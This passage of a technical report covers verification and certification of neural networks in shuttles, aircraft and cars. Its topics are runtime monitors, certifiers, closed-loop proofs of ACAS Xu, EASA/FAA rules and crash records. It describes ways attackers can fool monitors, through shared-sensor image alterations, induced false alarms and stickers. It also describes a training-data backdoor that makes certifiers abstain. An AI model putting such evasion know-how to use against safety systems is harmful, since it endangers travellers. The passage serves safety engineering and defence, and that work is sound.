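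The shuttle's proof assumes that the monitor receives the true distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from the same camera that feeds the network, an attacker may be able to cause errors in both. If an altered image makes an obstacle 40 metres away appear to be 70 metres away, the monitor detects no problem and the shuttle hits the obstacle. A radar measurement would help, provided the same attack does not affect the radar.

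Separate sensors may also depend on each other. In the Collins design, the image-processing monitor could reset the satellite-based position, and either could supply the starting point for the inertial estimate. A false line painted on the runway might therefore corrupt all three. The demonstration used badly trained networks rather than an attack on the camera.

Independent sensors are easier to find for some tasks than for others. Satellite navigation can show that an aircraft is leaving the runway, regardless of the network's output from its images. But when the network's task is to detect people, a monitor that could reliably detect the network's misses would itself be a person detector. Cofer asks whether engineers can make monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

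A safe fallback may not exist. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but one in flight cannot, and a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. Torens and colleagues suggest that an air taxi that cannot land could hover, go elsewhere or ask a pilot for help, but note that these options can run out. A human fallback also needs time. If a remote driver took five seconds to start braking, the shuttle's monitor would have to hand over at 215 metres instead of 54.

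A cautious monitor causes false alarms. The shuttle's monitor treats everything ahead as a stationary obstacle, so at 20 m/s it requires a gap of 54 metres. Drivers who stay two seconds behind the car in front leave only 40 metres. In ordinary traffic the shuttle would brake constantly, and its operator might be tempted to switch the monitor off. A less cautious rule could allow for the time the car ahead needs to stop, but the proof would then depend on assumptions about other drivers. ASTM advises designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching between controllers.

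An attacker can also cause false alarms. A cardboard box in the road is enough to stop the shuttle. Stopping is safer than a collision, but stopping every shuttle in a city at once could block ambulances. The fallback must therefore be safe even if the system uses it all the time.

### Certifying each input and abstaining

Certifying each camera image as it arrives is also a form of runtime monitoring. The system acts on certified decisions and otherwise abstains and relies on the fallback. Let c be the share of images that are correct and certified, and w the share that are wrong but certified. The monitor cannot tell these apart, so

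abstention rate = 1 − c − w

A low abstention rate does not show that the system is safe. Suppose c is 66% and the network is wrong on 16.5% of images. If none of the wrong decisions can be certified, the system abstains on 34% of images and never accepts an error. If all of them can be certified, it abstains on only 17.5% of images, but 20% of the decisions it accepts are wrong.

Even a much better network would abstain often at ten images per second.

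| Share of images certified | Abstentions per hour |
|---|---|
| 66% | about 12,200 |
| 99% | 360 |
| 99.99% | 3.6 |
| 99.9999% | 0.036, or one every 28 hours |

The system could ignore a single abstention and wait for the next image, but each extra image adds about 3 metres to the switching distance for the shuttle at 20 m/s. Consecutive images also tend to be hard to certify for the same reason, so the next one may also fail. The certifier also has to finish within a tenth of a second, which rules out the slower verifiers.

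Attackers can deliberately make a certifier abstain. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) showed in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that tampering with 1% of the training data can reduce the share of images certified by up to 95 percentage points when the images contain a chosen trigger. The certificates remain valid, but the system may have to use its fallback for nearly all images with the trigger.

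### Proving the whole loop

Closed-loop verification combines the network with a model of the vehicle. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, bounds the commands the network could give from those states, and uses the equations of motion to compute every state that could follow. It repeats this for each time step and checks whether any of the sets contains an unsafe state.

Suppose an aircraft is e metres from the centreline, and every 0.1 seconds a network sets its sideways speed u. A verifier has proved that u always lies within 0.5 m/s of −e for distances up to 2 metres, so the network steers back towards the line but imprecisely. The next distance is e + 0.1u, which gives

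|next e| ≤ 0.9 × |e| + 0.05

An aircraft that starts within 1 metre of the line is within 0.95 metres after one step and 0.905 metres after two, and the bound approaches 0.5 metres. The aircraft therefore stays within 1 metre of the line however long it taxis.

A cruder verifier might keep only the range of u, from −1.5 to 1.5, and ignore how u depends on e. It would have to allow for an aircraft on the far left steering further left, so its bound would grow to 1.15 metres after one step and exceed 2 metres after six. The proof would fail even though the aircraft is just as safe. These errors accumulate at every step, which makes long closed-loop proofs difficult.

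### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

The ACAS Xu networks show why proofs need to cover the whole control loop. The properties researchers had proved for them concern single advisories, such as the turn when an intruder approaches head-on. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that such properties do not prove that the aircraft will miss each other. The system issues a new advisory every second, and a later one may undo an earlier one.

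The assumed conditions were as easy as possible for the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. A collision meant that the two aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally at the same altitude.

Bak and Tran divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each, computing where the aircraft could have been one second before. They then ran the networks to check whether the networks would have given the command that led to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier state was possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. To keep the number of network runs finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks.

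The search usually found a collision within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the same encounters without rounding, the aircraft still collided, so the grid was not the cause. In one case, the intruder was so fast that the turn came too late. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system commanded a turn that brought it back. In a third, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. The two angles are the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

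They could prove safety only for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than airliners normally cruise, and they found another collision at 964 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and applies to the version with rounding, so a manufacturer would have to install the rounding too.

Random testing would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When they were losing vertical separation, only about one batch in 14 contained any. In every simulated collision, the system's own aircraft was flying at 452 feet per second or slower.

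These results concern an early prototype and do not show that later versions of ACAS Xu have the same faults. No collision-avoidance system can prevent every collision, since a fast intruder could deliberately chase an aircraft. Developers therefore usually compare the number of collisions with and without the system. But a system that reduces the total can still cause some collisions that would not have happened otherwise, such as the one after the turn back into the intruder's path.

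*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports closed-loop safety proofs for two simplified systems, one that advises climbs and descents and one that advises turns. According to Bak and Tran, the proof for the turning system assumed fixed speeds for both aircraft and took 227 processor hours. They proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same fixed speeds, again with rounding, in about a minute on a server with 128 processors. They found the collisions when they allowed the speeds to vary.

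*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checks whether a network always chooses from a set of advisories that other researchers have already proved safe for unlimited time. The verifier needs no model of the aircraft's motion because the earlier proof covers it. The check found a network that issued an unsafe advisory for a climbing aircraft to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Verifying properties of the network alone can therefore be enough, if someone has first proved that those properties imply safety in flight.

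### The size of systems in 2026

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines both directions, computing forwards from the starting states for most of the period and backwards from the unsafe states for the last few steps. If the two sets do not overlap at the step where the calculations meet, and no earlier set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe. A similar calculation shows that it reaches its goal. The table gives the times for the largest networks tested.

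| System | State variables | Network | Simulated time | Forwards only | FABRIC, safety and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving cart | 4 | 3 layers of 200 neurons | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Simplified car | 4 | 1 layer of 1,000 neurons | 10 seconds | 49 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Aircraft orientation | 6 | 3 layers of 128 neurons | 1 second | 2 hours | 4 hours |

The combined method helps with the car but takes longer on the other two systems. All three proofs cover short periods and start from small sets of states. The car's starting positions, for example, fill a square with sides of 0.05 in an area 24 units wide. Thousands of such proofs might be needed to cover ordinary driving.

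None of these networks uses a camera. A closed-loop proof for a network that did would also need a model of the image the camera would produce from every position.

### What engineers must prove instead

Each method removes some of the burden of proof from the network and adds obligations elsewhere.

| Method | Still necessary for the network | Necessary for the rest of the system |
|---|---|---|
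| Simplex with independent sensors | It works well enough that the fallback seldom takes over | The monitor detects danger in time, the switch works, and the fallback can recover from every state in which it takes over |
| Certifying each input | Nearly all inputs can be certified, and the certified decisions are right | The certifier is sound and fast enough, and the fallback can handle every abstention |
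| Closed-loop verification | Its commands stay within proved bounds in every state the system can reach | The models of the vehicle and its sensors are accurate, and the proof covers all starting states |

Under the ASTM standard, the danger that a network failure would cause determines how rigorously engineers must develop the monitor, the switch and the fallback. If the network's failure could be catastrophic, they cannot treat these parts as minor additions. Suppose the network would cause an accident once in 100 hours without protection, and the target is one accident in a billion hours. The protection may then fail at most once in

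10⁻² / 10⁻⁹ = 10 million interventions

Testing alone would require about 30 million interventions without a failure to support this with 95% confidence. A proof is more realistic for a braking rule with three lines of arithmetic than for a network with millions of weights, though engineers would still need evidence about the brakes and sensors.

The calculation also assumes that the network's failures do not make the protection more likely to fail, which would be false if low sun blinded both the network and the monitor. An attacker who learned to make the network fail every hour would cause 100 times as many accidents with the same protection. The network's robustness therefore still matters even with a good monitor, because it limits how often the system depends on the fallback.

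The burden cannot move in this way when the network supplies the information that safety depends on, such as whether someone is standing on the landing site. A closed-loop proof has to assume that this information is correct, and a monitor needs another source for it. Engineers must either add an independent way to detect people or show that the network itself is reliable enough.

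## Aviation: which neural networks can be approved

Aviation authorities are willing to approve some neural networks, provided a failure would have limited effects. Neither the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the FAA has a settled way to approve one whose failure could cause a crash. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is writing general guidance before it approves the first applications, while the FAA is learning from individual projects before it sets general rules.

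### EASA's limit on criticality

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on AI, published in March 2024, classifies AI systems into three levels by how much they may do without a person. At level 1, the system helps a person who makes every decision and carries out every action. At level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or plays no part.

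These AI levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which depend on the consequences of a failure. A network that only shows pilots where the runway is would be level 1 AI, but a wrong position could still be catastrophic if pilots relied on it in poor visibility.

EASA's main restriction, stated in the concept paper, is that it would initially accept only applications whose machine-learning constituents contain no items at assurance level A or B. (A constituent is the network and the conventional software or hardware that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.) EASA explained that it had little operating experience with its guidance, and that applicants had no accepted way yet to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. Methods for networks that learn from unlabelled data are even less mature, so EASA would accept those only at level D.

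The table compares these limits with the August 2025 draft of ED-324, the planned international standard for machine learning in aviation.

| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | EASA, labelled training data | EASA, unlabelled training data | Draft ED-324 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Not at first | Not at first | Not covered |
| B | Hazardous | Not at first | Not at first | Not covered |
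| C | Major | Yes | Not at first | Labelled data only |
| D | Minor | Yes | Yes | Labelled data only |

The limit excludes the functions where an adversarial example could do the most harm, such as autopilots (level A) and braking systems (level B).

Applicants cannot easily avoid the limit by surrounding the network with other components. In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes develop a component to a lower level if an independent component compensates for its failures. EASA allows no such reduction for items within a machine-learning constituent. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that a network needs the full rigour of its assigned level even when it is a small part of a larger system. For instance, two networks could not each drop a level by checking each other. It is less clear how far a monitor outside the constituent, as in the Simplex architecture, could lower the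 level initially assigned to the constituent.

### What learning assurance asks for

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the finished component and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for learning, so the process looks like a W. The applicant defines the operational design domain, collects data that represent it, trains the model and freezes it. After checking the frozen model, the applicant converts it for the aircraft's computer, shows that it still behaves the same and tests it within the system. The guidance does not cover models that keep learning in flight.

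Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise several of EASA's numbered objectives.

| Objectives | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Set quality requirements for the data, such as completeness and correct labels, and check the data against them |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose measures of performance and test the model against them on independent data that reflect operating conditions |
| LM-03 | Identify the hardware and software used for training, and qualify them if the evidence relies on them |
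| LM-04 | Give quantified bounds on how well the model generalises to new inputs |
| LM-06 | Document each conversion of the trained model and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour |

Bezzecchi and colleagues take robustness to include resilience to small input changes and noise, and acceptable behaviour in adverse or abnormal situations. Applicants can combine tests on varied and difficult data with theoretical analysis, including robustness guarantees. EASA is also exploring formal methods as a means of compliance, and has studied them jointly with Collins Aerospace. A robustness certificate is therefore admissible in principle. But Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the theoretical analysis should show that the model will not fail on new inputs, which a certificate of local robustness cannot do.

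The objective on conversion matters for proofs too, because the applicant would need either a proof that accounts for rounding on the aircraft's computer or separate evidence that the original and converted networks agree.

### Why generalisation bounds are hard to supply

LM-04 is the objective that EASA itself picks out as difficult. A textbook bound illustrates the problem. Suppose a network has d weights, each stored in 32 bits, and learns from n independent examples. There are at most 2^(32d) different networks of this design. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every one of them satisfies

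true error rate ≤ error rate on the training data + √( (32d × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The term with d is there because training selects from so many possible networks that some could do well on the training data by luck. The next table uses a million training examples and δ = 0.001.

| Number of weights | Possible increase in the error rate on new inputs |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.5 percentage points |
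| 10,000 | 33 percentage points |
| 100,000 | More than 100 percentage points, so the bound says nothing |

Researchers have sharper bounds, but this one shows why a compact network is easier to justify than a large image network. A separate test set removes the term with d, because the developer chooses the network before the test begins. A million test examples then limit the difference to about 0.2 percentage points for a network of any size.

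Both calculations assume that the aircraft will encounter inputs from the same source as the data, which is why EASA so strongly emphasizes the operational design domain and representative data. They also concern average error, so they don't cover an attacker who searches for rare failures.

EASA has paid for research to fill these gaps. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the two-year Machine Learning Application Approval project, whose final report EASA has published. The project was meant to find practical means of compliance for learning assurance, including ways to assess generalisation, data completeness and robustness. But EASA warned in Issue 02 that current technology might not meet some of its objectives. If the applicant cannot explain a network well enough to satisfy them all, the guidance calls for additional measures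 to reduce the remaining risk.

### Deliberate attacks: safety or information security?

European guidance covers accidental disturbances and attacks separately. Learning assurance covers resistance to noise and other small input changes. Deliberate tampering would normally fall under information security, for which the concept paper requires an assessment in addition to the safety assessment. EASA notes that both are already mandatory in aviation. It keeps their principles but adds guidance for AI. The terms of reference for EASA's AI rulemaking also list Part-IS, the EU's aviation information-security regulation, among the rules concerned.

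SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing the joint standard of that name, places information security outside the scope of the first edition. The committee approved a subgroup on security only in July 2025. An applicant could therefore follow the entire draft without considering an attacker, and would need a separate security process to cover attacks.

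The same robustness certificate could serve as evidence in both the safety and security assessments. For safety, the applicant would have to show that the set of perturbations it covers includes the disturbances that occur in service, whereas for security they would have to show that an attacker cannot go beyond that set. An attacker can easily do so with a sticker.

### The unfinished joint standard

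Authorities can accept each other's approvals more easily when both rely on the same standard, as they do with DO-178C for conventional software. In 2019 SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee to write an equivalent for machine learning. The standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

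According to the committee's 2025 presentation, the first edition covers only frozen models trained on labelled data, up to level C. If the safety assessment assigns a higher level, the developer cannot use the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

The standard is also late. A first ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then planned to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026 and the next meeting as 7 December. A report on information security has the same target date. The supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, should follow in June 2027.

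For air traffic management, the draft standard is more permissive than EASA's guidance. Ground systems have their own assurance scales, on which level 1 is the strictest. EASA said it would not initially accept networks at levels 1 to 3 on one scale or levels 1 and 2 on another, but the draft covers level 3 on the first and level 2 on the second.

The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. It also describes safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds, with some accepted error. Together, these statements suggest that a network can make mistakes and still count as correct if it meets its required error rate. An adversarial example would then make the network incorrect only if a written requirement covered that kind of change to the input.

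### Europe's proposed rules

EASA's concept papers are guidance for individual projects, and binding rules are still in preparation. On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, as a draft for comment, partly to apply the EU AI Act's requirements to aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI levels 1 and 2 and models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. EASA expects the new rules to maintain the current level of safety.

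In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the proposal's consequences for aviation training, EASA explains that the proposal deliberately keeps a limit on how critical AI systems may be at first and prohibits learning during operation. Developers would have to retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. They would also have to verify its performance and robustness, and monitor it in service.

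Public comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas, such as aircraft design and air traffic management. It does not appear in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, which lists proposals through the end of April 2026. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first proposal or issued the second.

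Meanwhile, EASA has extended its guidance to more autonomous systems. On 3 June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. The new issue adds level 3 AI, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also covers operations where the human user is remote or absent.

Approval of level 3 AI could come long after guidance for it. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for level 2 systems or for level 3 systems that a person can override. He gave 2050 for systems nobody can override. These dates are second-hand, and a flight school has no special knowledge of certification projects.

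### The FAA's measurements of the finished model

The FAA held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. The roadmap favours existing aviation processes wherever they are adequate and recommends starting with narrow, low-criticality functions. Like EASA, the FAA will begin with models that do not change after deployment.

According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, the assurance of such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance. Where existing processes leave gaps, the FAA fills them project by project through issue papers. Each issue paper records a new certification question and how the applicant will show compliance.

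In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to set requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them. The definitions below come from Bezzecchi and colleagues. The examples are invented and concern a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
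|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data | The difference from surveyed distances |
| Behaviour | The outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What the network returns in snow if it is meant for clear runways |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | The average error on future landings |
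| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | How often the true distance is within one metre of the estimate |
| Sensitivity | The change in the output when the input changes | How far the estimate moves when the picture gets slightly brighter |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Whether the pictures include every permitted height and light level |

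Sensitivity is the characteristic closest to adversarial robustness, but the definition does not specify how to measure it. A developer could report the typical effect of random noise, which tests can estimate, or the effect of the worst change of the same size, which was about thirty times as large for the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs. For a deep network, only a proof can set an upper limit on the worst-case effect.

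The FAA's distinction between intended and unintended behaviour does not help with adversarial examples either. If the operational design domain specifies daylight and a range of heights, a slightly altered picture taken in daylight at a permitted height is probably still inside it. The network's wrong answer then counts as an error within intended behaviour. Precision and expected error are statistical measures, so a failure that almost never occurs by chance would hardly affect them. An applicant could report good figures for both and still have a network that an attacker can fool at will, unless the sensitivity requirement refers to the worst case.

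The FAA prefers to measure the finished model and considers the draft joint standard too focused on the development process. This concern is reasonable, because a developer can document every step of training and still produce a fragile network. However, measurements can support only modest claims about failure rates. By the 3/T rule, an applicant would need 300,000 failure-free hours to support a claim that the model meets the limit for major failure conditions, and 30 million for hazardous ones.

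Authorities approve conventional software at levels A and B because they trust the development process. For neural networks at those levels, they have neither a process they trust nor a test that is long enough. This may explain why the limit for approving neural networks currently lies between levels B and C.

### The Collins cruise-level network

The FAA's best-documented case is the compact Collins Aerospace network that suggests cruising altitudes, a function called Recommended Cruise Level. Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial because little could go wrong. The pilot decides whether to follow its recommendations, and it is level D.

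Collins began by submitting a white paper with three kinds of information:

- the network's design, its intended use and the conditions in which it would operate
- the training data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and how it had trained the network
- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. Being only one component of a larger piece of software did not exempt the network from any of the usual assurance.

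The issue paper establishes a way to show compliance, but authorising a product that contains the network is a separate step. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude from the project that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms. The project supports this for a small advisory network that can be compared with an older algorithm, but it provides little evidence about camera networks, which have no such reference. Their account of the white paper does not mention attacks on the network or proofs about it.

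Even this simple function shows why approval should cover more than the network. Suppose the network's output changes by at most 0.05 feet for each kilogram of aircraft weight. A weight error of 500 kg then changes the output by at most 25 feet. But if later software rounds the output to the nearest 1,000 feet, 35,490 becomes 35,000 and 35,515 becomes 36,000, so a 25-foot change in the output changes the recommendation by 1,000 feet. This is harmless here because both altitudes are reasonable. In a more critical function, a proof would have to include the rounding step, which is part of what EASA calls the constituent.

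### The first European approvals

Europe has also begun handling applications, using project documents similar to the FAA's issue papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several manufacturers and suppliers had applied and that EASA expected to grant the first formal approvals by the end of that year. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the likely candidates were systems that warn of runway overruns, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

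No one has yet publicly confirmed that these approvals followed. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says AI is being explored as an aid to aircrew and names no approved product. Ryan's report from EASA's own AI conference that month describes demonstrations, including a cockpit system that helps crews compare options while the pilot makes the decision. EASA may have approved something without publicity, but a developer cannot yet point to a well-documented European precedent.

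### Industry's complaint and the agencies' caution

Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that developers may have to certify the same system twice, and that the extra cost could make machine learning in aircraft uneconomic. They give no cost figures, and their employers would benefit from a simpler process. But EASA does want evidence that the applicant controlled the data and the learning process, while the FAA wants requirements and measurements for six characteristics of the deployed model. Test results and descriptions of the operating conditions could serve both agencies, but a sensitivity measurement can't replace documentation of the training process, or vice versa. In *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation*, Warwick attributes the difficulty of aligning the two agencies to their very different ways of making rules.

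Bezzecchi and colleagues also ask the agencies to publish more detailed papers on common uses, so that developers know what to expect before they apply. They propose joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing US–EU safety agreement, under which each side can accept the other's findings. Until then, they advise developers to build components that meet whichever side's requirement is stricter.

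Delays to the joint standard, ED-324, make this harder. EASA wants to use the standard in its rulemaking and was already worried in 2025 that it would arrive too late. EASA will recognize it only if it continues to cover both aircraft and air traffic management, deals with the whole process, and reflects practice across a wide range of industry projects.

The agencies have technical reasons for moving slowly. In its conference paper, EASA says that a model's performance depends heavily on its data, and that engineers may be unable to derive its full behaviour from written requirements. Cyber threats, model updates and changes in operating conditions can affect the model, and people may trust its output too much or too little. EASA insists that AI must not lower the level of safety expected in aviation. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne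 Systems* (2026), a US report on research from 2021 to 2024, also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

Some users want the authorities to be stricter. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI should meet the same standards as any other aircraft system and that systems nobody can understand or trace are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. It also wants humans to keep all decision-making authority, which protects its members' role as well as passengers. Taken literally, its demand for traceability would exclude most large image networks, regardless of how well they performed or what had been proved about them.

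Formal methods could ease some of these concerns. In the talk *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov, a Collins engineer, expects them to play a large part in bringing machine learning on board aircraft. EASA's conference paper also suggests a sensible rule that AI tools used in safety work need qualification if people rely on their output without checking it independently. Under this rule, an AI agent that searches for adversarial examples would need much more scrutiny when it reports finding none than when it produces one.

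EASA says it will revisit the limit on levels A and B as it gains experience. Approvals at levels C and D will show whether learning assurance catches ordinary mistakes in data and training. They will show less about resistance to attack, because few people have a reason to attack a system that recommends cruising altitudes.

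## Cars, medical devices and EU law

Aviation authorities currently keep neural networks out of functions whose failure could cause a crash, but authorities for cars and medical devices have set no such limit. Driverless taxis that use neural networks carry passengers in several American cities, and hospitals use them to look for tumours and strokes. No authority required a proof that these networks are robust. Their manufacturers rely instead on crash records, clinical studies, documented risk assessments and, in medicine, a doctor who can disagree with the network's output.

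### Standards for road vehicles

Carmakers work with several safety standards, each for a different cause of accidents. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a programming error. It grades the rigour of development from A to D, with D the strictest, the reverse of aviation's scale. ISO/IEC (2025), in a draft specification on verifying AI systems, notes that ISO 26262 recommends formal methods, which include mathematical proof, for certain safety-critical systems. A manufacturer can use another method if it can justify doing so.

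An adversarial example can cause an error while the camera, the chip and the program all work as designed, so it is not a malfunction in this sense. It is closer to the hazards that ISO 21448 covers, which arise without any fault, as when a camera system overlooks a pedestrian in low sun. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such errors, improve the system, and argue that any undiscovered conditions are rare enough. The standard covers robustness to weather, dirt and sensor noise, but leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity engineering, which has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Both teams can therefore overlook an altered traffic sign. The safety engineers may regard it as an attack, while the security engineers, who mostly protect computers and networks, may not consider that someone could put tape on a sign.

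ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to machine learning. It treats robustness as one of several safety properties of a model. The manufacturer derives requirements for these properties from the vehicle's safety requirements and argues from evidence that the model meets them. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case. It lists the subjects the case must cover, including machine learning, and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no threshold for passing. Under either standard, the evidence could include a robustness certificate, attack tests, or an argument that radar and laser sensors keep the vehicle safe when an attack fools the camera.

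### The United Nations rules on automated driving

The first worldwide rules for automated driving systems take the same approach. A United Nations forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted two instruments with a shared technical basis, because countries belong to different vehicle treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview, explains the difference:

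- UN Regulation No. 185 is for the EU, Japan and other places where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals.
- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law.

Regulation No. 185 can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and under the treaty procedure the regulation counts as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. Early reports, including UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), had expected the rules to enter into force within about a month. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving as of May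 2026.

Under both instruments, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer submits a safety case backed by simulation, track tests and road trials, and an authority or assessor reviews it. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report significant safety events. The rules prescribe no fixed set of tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance would let manufacturers explain how they apply the comparison with a human driver and would not presume any method better than another.

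An authority that compares a car with a competent driver could catch failures on adversarial examples or miss them, depending on how it makes the comparison. People can still read an altered stop sign correctly, so a competent driver would stop. A car that ignores the sign fails if the authority compares the two situation by situation, but passes a comparison of overall crash rates as long as altered signs are rare.

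Vehicle security has its own regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which requires manufacturers to carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, test their protective measures before approval and report on new attacks at least once a year. The approval authority tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle, and must refuse approval if the manufacturer has left identified risks untreated. The listed threats mostly concern servers, messages, software updates and ports. Entries such as interference with sensors come closest to an adversarial example. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, so an authority could ask about stickers on signs. But the regulation specifies no perturbation set, attack method or acceptable success rate for such attacks.

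The motoring federation FIA welcomed the new driving rules but cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they are a beginning and do not definitively validate the technology. GlobalAutoRegs lists a request to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### What the crash records show

The strongest public evidence for driverless cars comes from real-world driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same places and years (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

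Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes involving various companies' cars, 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those, or about 1.3 per million miles, compared with an estimated rate of about 4 per million for human drivers.

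Waymo publishes its own, longer record using the same federal crash reports. It compares them with police-reported crash rates, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021–2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Crashes a person would report to the police | 68% fewer | Not among the headline figures |
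| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | Not given | 95% fewer |

The two records overlap, so their agreement on injuries is not independent confirmation. The results also depend on the city and the type of crash counted. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, IIHS found 4% more crashes. Waymo describes IIHS as a research partner, but IIHS also criticises the data. Other companies do not publish their driverless miles, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS considers the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

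Even so, a reduction of this size is good evidence that these cars handle ordinary glare, dirt and damaged signs well enough to crash less than people do. The evidence concerns the whole vehicle, including its several kinds of sensor, its maps and its fallback behaviour, so the camera network could be quite fragile without affecting the crash totals.

The records contain almost no information about deliberate attacks, because neither set of figures separates out crashes that someone caused on purpose. If nobody attacked the cars, the crash rate would be the same whether attacks always succeed or never do. If the cars instead met 100 altered signs in those 50 million miles, and one in 20 caused a crash, five of Waymo's 64 crashes would have come from attacks. Without those five, the total would have been 59 and the rate about 70% below the human one instead of 68%, a difference too small to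 reveal the weakness.

### Medical devices and the FDA

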